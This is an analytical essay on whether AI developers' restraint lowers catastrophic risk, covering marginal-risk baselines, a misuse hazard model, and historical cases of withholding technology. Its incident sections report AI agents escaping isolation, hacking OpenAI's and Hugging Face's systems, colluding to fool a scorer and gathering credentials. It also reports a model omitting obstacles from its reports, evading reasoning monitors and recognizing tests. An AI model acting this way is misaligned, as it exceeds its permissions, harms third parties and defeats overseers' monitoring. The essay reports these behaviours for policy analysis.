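Whether one measure can block several routes matters more for policy. The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. If C2 and C3 both depend on an AI running for weeks without supervision, good supervision blocks both routes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same logic when they propose controlling chips, which every route to superintelligence seems to need. The gradual route is the hardest to block with supervision, because people hand over control of the economy willingly and there may be no forbidden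 act to detect.

### Why the builder might matter

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices and is not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

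If he is right, premise 3 is false as a general rule, because a replacement could be much more or much less dangerous than the developer it replaces. But this only partly helps the case for being a careful developer, because a careful company's system does not make a careless company's system any safer. If either system could be enough for a catastrophe, most of the risk comes from the careless company's. To reduce that risk, the careful company has to displace the other company, influence it or defend against it. Amodei relies on influence and defense. He expects other companies to copy good practices, and he expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI.

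Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees that developers can make the risks much worse through mistakes. He also agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that this will continue. He writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches, and that if the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone.

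So the two sides could agree that Anthropic is the most careful developer in the world and still disagree about premise 3. Who builds the system matters a great deal if extra care lowers the chance that it is catastrophic from 20 percent to 2, but very little if the drop is from 99 percent to 95.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far about a shared cause comes from a July 2026 incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a "warning shot". OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which can take actions on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet. They got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

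METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI found that their efforts did not improve their scores.

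OpenAI traced the behavior to four patterns: agents cheated for reward, kept going at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, since nobody had asked for it and it came from ordinary training to succeed at tasks. Other agents read the same messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

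Much of the explanation is specific to OpenAI. It was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning during these tests, and it believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a later test, the company found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Such a large difference from the setup alone is strong evidence that a developer's choices affect what its models do.

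Other companies had trouble too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems. All four happened in hacking tests from the same outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

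Anthropic now attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had earlier blamed the configuration error. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter that it later walked back. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives good reason to reject that explanation. In the test, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

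Each incident therefore had local causes and one that the companies seem to share. OpenAI's lapse was in monitoring and isolation, and Anthropic's was in checking a partner's work, but in both cases the models were ready to do harm to finish a task. Fixing the local lapse would probably have prevented that incident, but the same tendency could still combine with a lapse elsewhere to cause another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, seems to accept this, since he warns against treating the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure and thinks every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

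OpenAI's response also bears on Soares's judgment about competence. In 2022 he dismissed the hope that a warning shot would wake people up. This one had some effect, since OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. But one of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, and the leaders who dealt with the first security incident in early July did not realize what it meant.

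### How much do models and developers differ?

Two models from the same company can behave differently. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt. This comparison is rough, because a model that runs more agents will account for more of the activity. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI got by changing the setup is stronger evidence.

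That reduction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shared method determines a model's behavior whatever the developer does. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that idea, though. It concerns systems so capable that a remaining fault can't be corrected, and a much lower rate of misbehavior can still leave plenty of faults. Suppose a developer cuts the rate at which a model breaks its limits from 40 percent of tasks to 3 percent. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one violation is still 95 percent, where before it was almost certain. Even that large an improvement does little to prevent a first violation, so it isn't enough unless people can catch and repair each one.

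Test results may also make an improvement look larger than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

Differences between companies are harder to establish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report does not show which was safest. Longterm Wiki reports that no major company scored above a D on planning for extinction-level risks in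 the 2025 AI Safety Index.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in its models and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser faults. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

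METR agreed with the rating but disagreed with much of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it does not show that the company's alignment work had failed. But if limited capability kept the risk low, that protection did not come from the developer's care, and any developer would lose it once its models became dangerously capable.

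The risk may not stay low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The evidence so far shows that developers can change how often their models misbehave, so premise 3 is doubtful for systems that people can still monitor and correct. For systems that people can no longer monitor and correct, no developer has shown that its care would prevent a catastrophe, and premise 3 could well be true.

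### What would tell the two views apart?

The most useful comparison would have outside evaluators run the same tests on equally capable models from different developers, with freedom to publish the results by name. If it matters who builds the system, the more careful developers' models should misbehave less, and the gap should persist or widen as capability grows. If the problem is the method developers share, the gap should shrink as the models improve. The models would also have to be unable to recognize the tests, because otherwise a careful developer's model might do better only because it is better at noticing them.

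Investigating incidents would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, and that it wants companies to log them and investigate the models' underlying motives in the worst cases. If investigators traced the persistence of OpenAI's agents to a type of training that other developers had avoided, and those developers' models gave up safely on impossible tasks, that would favor Amodei's view. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If the same tendency kept returning in new forms with each more capable generation despite such fixes, that would favor Yudkowsky and Soares.

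Good behavior from today's models can't refute the book's thesis, because the thesis is about systems that nobody has built. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Evidence from models can still make one view more likely than the other, but it has to arrive early enough to act on. Amodei has promised to stop if building AI safely proves impossible, which would require somebody to notice that it is impossible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

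## What changes when one would-be misuser, or one model, is removed?

Misuse leads to catastrophe only if somebody attempts it and has a tool that makes it possible. Police can stop one person, but that achieves little when many others are likely to do the same thing. Even if hardly anybody wants a model's help with misuse, a developer achieves little by withholding it when people can get the same help from another model.

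### How many people have the means?

John Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why nobody has detected an alien civilization. One possibility is that technical civilizations don't last, because their technology eventually gives many individuals the means to end them. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states that have such means. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

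C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the formula for independent developers again, with one year of one person's access in place of each developer. When P is small, the yearly hazard is E × P, and the median wait for a catastrophe is about 0.7 years divided by that hazard. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic use per year, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of catastrophe within a year | Chance if half as many have access | Median wait | Median wait if half as many have access |
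|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 69 years | 139 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | 9% | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 8 months | 17 months |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% | 25 days | 51 days |

If 10,000 people have access, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and halving the number with access halves that chance. If 10 million have access, we would expect ten catastrophic uses a year, assuming civilization could survive the first. Halving access would still leave five, so the probability of at least one would hardly change. To get back to 1 percent a year, governments would have to take access away from 99.9 percent of the 10 million.

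The effect of stopping a single person changes even more. Stopping one of the 10,000 people removes 99 percent of the risk that person posed within the year, but stopping one of the 10 million removes only about 0.005 percent.

Sotos got the figure of 180,000 by counting the names in the medical literature that appeared on five or more articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He used it as a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit some future biological method, though he thought that far fewer were actually engineering organisms. E includes only people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale, so he put E at about 2 when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

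So having many potential misusers makes partial measures ineffective only when the total hazard is already high. Whether it is high depends on the period considered. Over a thousand years, 10,000 people accumulate the same hazard as 10 million people do in one year, so halving access would again lower the probability only from 99.995 to 99.3 percent. Anyone who calls partial controls pointless because "it will happen eventually" is implicitly choosing a long period. But halving access doubles the median wait in every row of the table. That added time might be enough to develop a defense if it is 70 years, but almost certainly not if it is 25 days.

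### How realistic is the model?

Sotos assumes that everyone with access is equally dangerous, that they act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use always ends civilization. He defends the model as simple but not unreasonably simple. Some of these simplifications matter a great deal for deciding whom to stop.

People are not equally dangerous. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 people account for nine tenths of the hazard. Identifying those ten and removing their access would cut the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent. A rule that removed access for half of the others, but that those ten evaded, would cut it only to 0.95 percent. Halving access therefore halves the risk only if the restriction works as well on determined people as on everybody else, and it may well work less well on them.

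Would-be misusers also influence each other. One attack can inspire another, which makes stopping the first more valuable than Sotos's model implies. A failed attack might have the opposite effect by prompting governments to tighten controls, but Sotos ignores near misses. E, the number of people with access, is also unlikely to stay constant. If it starts at 10,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, the median wait falls from 69 years to about 43. An AI model that lets less skilled people do what only experts could do before might raise E much faster.

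The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows P. Sotos claims that allowing P to vary around its average would only make civilization's prospects worse. That is true if P differs from person to person, since one person who is certain to act is enough, but not if the uncertainty is about everyone at once. Suppose 10 million people have access to a method that has a 90 percent chance of not working for anybody. If it does work, each person has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of using it. P still averages one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe within a year is 10 percent instead of 99.995 percent.

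Halving access in this example leaves the chance at 10 percent, because 5 million people are easily enough if the method works at all. Partial measures can therefore fail even when the overall probability is low, since that probability may come from a small chance of an enormous hazard rather than from a hazard known to be modest.

Unlike removing one would-be misuser, a defense can protect against all of them at once. Sotos counts a defense as a reduction in E, since a person whose weapon no longer works doesn't have the means to end civilization. A complete defense takes E to zero whether it started at 10,000 or 10 million. He doubts that a complete defense is always possible, and points out that a newly invented remedy only helps if people detect the attack, then manufacture and distribute the remedy in time.

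### When people can switch tools

A person counts towards E whatever tool they would use, so withholding a model lowers E only by the number of people who have no substitute. Suppose 10,000 people could cause a catastrophe with model A, and 9,500 of them could do it with model B instead. Withholding A then lowers the hazard only from 1 percent a year to 0.95 percent. If B did not exist, withholding A would stop all 10,000 people. Even with B available, stopping any one person removes nearly all of the risk that person poses.

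A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that it wasn't enough to show that such a model could help with an attack, and that researchers had to show how much more it helped than existing technology. They found that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse.

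*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a method for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst specifies the threat, then assesses the existing risk and the existing defenses without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Because the method considers defenses, it could find that a model gives attackers something new but adds little risk if defenders can adapt easily.

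Models have become much more capable since 2024, but evaluation practice has changed less. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It proposes basing the level of scrutiny on that comparison. An open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring after release.

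However, a comparison made on the day of release can miss a large part of the risk. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, developers can't recall an open-weight model, and users can get around its safeguards, for example by training it further. Suppose closed model B would help an attacker just as much as open-weight model A on the day A comes out. A week later, B's owner could fix the fault that lets the attacker misuse it, ban the attacker, or withdraw the model. The attacker could still get the same help from A, because its parameters are public. Releasing A therefore creates a permanent backup cause, and the marginal risk of the release should include the harm that B's owner would otherwise have prevented.

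Even on the day of release, a rival model may not fully substitute for the one withheld. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists three conditions under which weakening one model's safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the rival model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together must not help them more than using one. The paper calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. In the example above, if only 60 percent of the 9,500 people knew about B and could get it running, withholding A would stop 4,300 people instead of 500.

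Substitution is also the wrong model for loss of control, where a system might cause a catastrophe by itself. The arithmetic for independent developers applies instead. A terrorist who already has one adequate AI assistant may gain little from a second. But if one system has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding another like it could double the chance, as Williams and colleagues note. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* likewise complains that each additional frontier system is another chance to get it wrong.

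### A baseline that moves

Most of the controversy over marginal risk is about the baseline, the situation an evaluator compares the new model to. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

If 10,000 capable people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and every new model increases the number of capable people by 20 percent, the first release adds only 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe. After 38 releases, there are more than 10 million capable people and the yearly probability is above 99.99 percent. No single release adds more than 6.7 points, so a limit of 7 points per release would not have blocked any of them. The 38th adds less than 0.02 points, because by then a catastrophe is nearly certain without it.

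*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers don't consistently say which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this buildup of risk a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts it with traditional safety engineering, which measures the severity and likelihood of harm before and after safeguards.

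A developer can also pass any test of this kind by taking smaller steps. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company could keep up the same pace with smaller, more frequent releases, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, together they raise it by about 10 percent.

Other industries use moving baselines without this problem. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That baseline can only move towards greater safety. The principle also suits railways better than open-weight models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new open-weight model joins all the earlier ones.

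Stating the added risk in absolute terms can reduce the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute figures would help early in the example, where a 20 percent increase means first 0.2 percentage points and later more than 6. They would not help at the end, when each release adds almost nothing because earlier releases have already created most of the risk.

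A fixed baseline does better there, because the 38th model would still look extremely dangerous compared with the technology of 2023. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that judging each model by its marginal risk may allow "risk creep". But it warns that fixed standards could disadvantage a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and it treats the choice as an open question.

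The developer of the 38th model has a better objection, that a fixed baseline doesn't measure what its decision would change. If the first 37 models are freely available, withholding one more prevents almost nothing, and a comparison with 2023 would hide this. The objection is correct, so two baselines are needed. A comparison with the current market estimates the removal effect of one model, while a comparison with a fixed date shows how dangerous the situation has become. A low marginal risk is therefore evidence that one developer's restraint would achieve little, but not that the situation is acceptable.

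The increases from the 38 releases add up to 99 percentage points, so anyone who kept a running total would see the danger coming. If governments had allowed a total increase of 5 points, the tenth release would have used it up. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, because ten companies with 5 points each could add 50 between them. Somebody would also need access to every company's evaluations to track the total. Williams and colleagues worry that a gradual rise could go unnoticed without a regulator or other body monitoring it.

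*marginal risk is bs* suggests a related idea, a cap on how fast a developer may increase the risk, which would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps. But such a cap only delays when the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes too high. Open-weight models can't be recalled, so the accounting for them has to be done in time to stop any release that would exceed the limit.

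### The but-for test in company policy and law

The choice of baseline matters in practice when a company or legislature writes it into a rule. In the first version of its safety framework, Meta (2025) reserved its "critical" threshold, at which it would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and whose risk could not be reduced. Williams and colleagues quote the framework's definition, under which a model is critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

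Meta's framework used a but-for test, under which a model was critical only if the attack could not happen without it. If two companies had models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical. Meta also had a lower threshold that avoided this problem, under which it would not release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario until it had reduced the risk. But the framework covered only outcomes that people could not already bring about with "existing tools and resources", and Meta did not specify whether other companies' AI models counted as existing tools.

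Meta changed both tests in April 2026. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces "uniquely enable" as the main standard with "substantially contribute to", which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Two equally dangerous models can both meet this standard. An outcome is now in scope if people couldn't bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's model no longer excludes it. The framework still uses "uniquely enable" in one part of the critical threshold, which applies when deployment would have that effect and Meta can't reduce the risk.

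The revised framework is stricter about what counts as dangerous but seems more permissive about what Meta may do with a dangerous model. The label on the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one below it changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level before deployment.

Some courts have also moved away from the but-for test. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable.

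*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, also uses a contribution standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

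The law then excludes some risks that would exist without the model. Information doesn't count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website that contains the same information, but apparently not another company's chatbot. Much like a pre-AI baseline, this rule prevents developers from using one AI model's risks to excuse another's.

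But if somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion might then cover the same information from the next chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not obviously apply to a model that takes actions or guides someone through a task. The definition affects what large developers must assess and report, but the law sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

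The *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026, shows how easily the protection could disappear. The bill copies California's exclusion, including the words about foundation models. But where California refers to expert-level assistance with a weapon, the bill refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", and makes no exception for assistance that is public only because another AI model provides it. Once one company released an open-weight model that gave such assistance, the same assistance from every later model might no longer count as a catastrophic risk under that part of the definition.

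The bill would also override state laws on catastrophic risk, and ARI, an advocacy group, says the override would take effect immediately. If Congress passes the bill in this form, its weaker wording could replace California's. Adding California's phrase, "from a source other than a foundation model", after "publicly available" would fix the problem.

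## When someone holds back, how often does someone else step in?

Past cases of restraint give some evidence of how often the prediction "If I do not build it, another actor will" comes true. In one case, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text, in February 2019 but withheld the trained model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. The company instead released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

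### Who copied GPT-2?

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). He also found that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, although his follow-up post, *Addendum*, describes the two as identical in most technical details.

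Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and put it online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated, and reported that the model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most datasets. The students had therefore released a nearly equivalent model six months into a delay that ended up lasting nine.

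The Brown students replicated the model that quickly partly because OpenAI had held back less than it seemed. They used the paper the company had published on its method and the tool it had released with the small models, which breaks text into pieces for training. They took most of their code from Grover, a similar model whose developers had also kept their largest versions private.

In the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), a reader called Larks suggests that if one country paused AI development, its rival might slow down too, because the rival had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Carl Shulman replies that there is some truth in this, but the rival would still close the gap, and the slowing would tend to come early, when it matters less. GPT-2 fits both comments. OpenAI's publications made copying easy, but once they were out, withholding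 the model itself could not delay copiers for long.

More than five groups could step in for OpenAI, and only one had to. If six groups each have an independent 70 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is 12 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most in favor of acting. That person isn't necessarily reckless. The Brown students thought that publishing would help people detect machine-written text, since the best detectors at the time were large language models.

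The students also argued that their efforts were "not unique" and that many others could do the same. OpenAI reasoned similarly. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated actors could replicate the results even if the company never released the model, and in November OpenAI noted that other developers had released larger models since August. The prediction that somebody else will publish is partly self-fulfilling, because the students acted on it and their publication then gave the next developer more evidence for it.

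OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, so the episode provides good evidence about replacement but little about harm. Any agreement would probably also have failed to keep such a model private for long. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, estimates that training one from scratch costs around $20, 2,500 times less than the students' estimate five years earlier.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept back

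Google announced a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept both from the general public. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release a chatbot. They left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. When a company holds back a product, its former employees may release a similar one because they still know how to build it.

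Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT within about eight months, on November 30. Anthropic and Google released their chatbots the following March, and Anthropic said it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

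Premise 1 held here, but the others' stepping back was not why OpenAI stepped in. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. If that is right, they hurried because they did not expect Google and Anthropic to keep waiting, and a company's restraint can't reassure rivals who don't know about it or don't believe in it.

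### A contract and a canceled release

The fastest replacement on record in AI took a few hours. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI had a comparable product ready and the customer was looking for a substitute, whereas nobody had been looking for a copy of GPT-2 in the same way.

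It is less clear whether OpenAI provided what Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic already supplied the military and refused only those two uses. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement respected the same two limits, and the company tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after critics complained that it left too much room. The Pentagon gained a new supplier, but it gained the uses that Anthropic had refused only if those limits don't hold.

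On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking back.

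Customers did not have to wait for a powerful model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated September 22, six days before OpenAI's announcement, so Opus 5.5 was already on the market and can't have been a response. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, at first only for selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) gives Carbon's score on one independent index as 59, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was already selling. Anyone could use Carbon from November 10, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google would probably have released it whatever OpenAI did.

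A week later, OpenAI itself released a replacement for the model it had shelved. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, seven weeks after the company had shelved GPT-6.1. The purpose of a delay is to replace a flawed model with a better one, so this would count in favor of restraint if GPT-6.2 lacked GPT-6.1's faults.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's main findings, which are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, they don't show how much of the deception that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 remains in its successor.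 OpenAI held back only that model, rather than all models at its level of capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### The physicists who kept quiet

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results long before AI developers did. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia University, asked colleagues not to publish on whether splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and that one refusal ended his attempt within weeks. Richard Rhodes describes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) how the group published its results that spring, and how two scientists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German war ministry within days about the prospect of a new explosive.

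Szilard had more success a year later. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, had found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. American physicists then organized a wider system of secrecy, which *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions as a model for AI: a journal checks a result and records who found it first, but holds back the details.

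German scientists tried to make the missing measurement themselves. Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded in 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German program instead relied on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway, and it still had no self-sustaining reactor when the war ended.

The historian Mark Walker is cautious about crediting Fermi's silence, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had recognized the problem of impurities, and army officials judged that purer graphite would cost too much. Fermi's paper might have changed the officials' minds, or it might have added nothing to what Hanle had already told them. The removal effect could therefore be anywhere from large to almost nothing, even though this is one of history's best-documented cases of restraint.

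Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He inferred that those countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

The wider history also counts against premise 1. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb did so because they believed that Germany was building one. The threat was real in 1939, when Germany had a uranium program and some of the best physicists in the world, but by 1942 the German army had decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies into Europe found that the German effort was nowhere close.

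### A rival that never stopped

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that the program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an outwardly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

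The Soviet Union carried on after the American withdrawal, but it is a poor example of replacement because it had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It was more like one of the five developers in the earlier arithmetic, who keep their own risk when another leaves. The American exit removed the chance that American weapons would leak, be stolen or be used by an American president, but it left the Soviet risk in place.

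Nixon's decision was also aimed at other possible replacements. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. By that reasoning, the American program was helping to create its own possible replacements. When the leader in a field holds back, the technology can stay expensive and obscure for everyone else, and counting only existing rivals would miss that benefit.

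### The edited babies

Biologists have been able to edit genes cheaply with a tool called CRISPR since about 2012. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make changes to embryos that their descendants would inherit until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Laboratories were not required to follow this recommendation.

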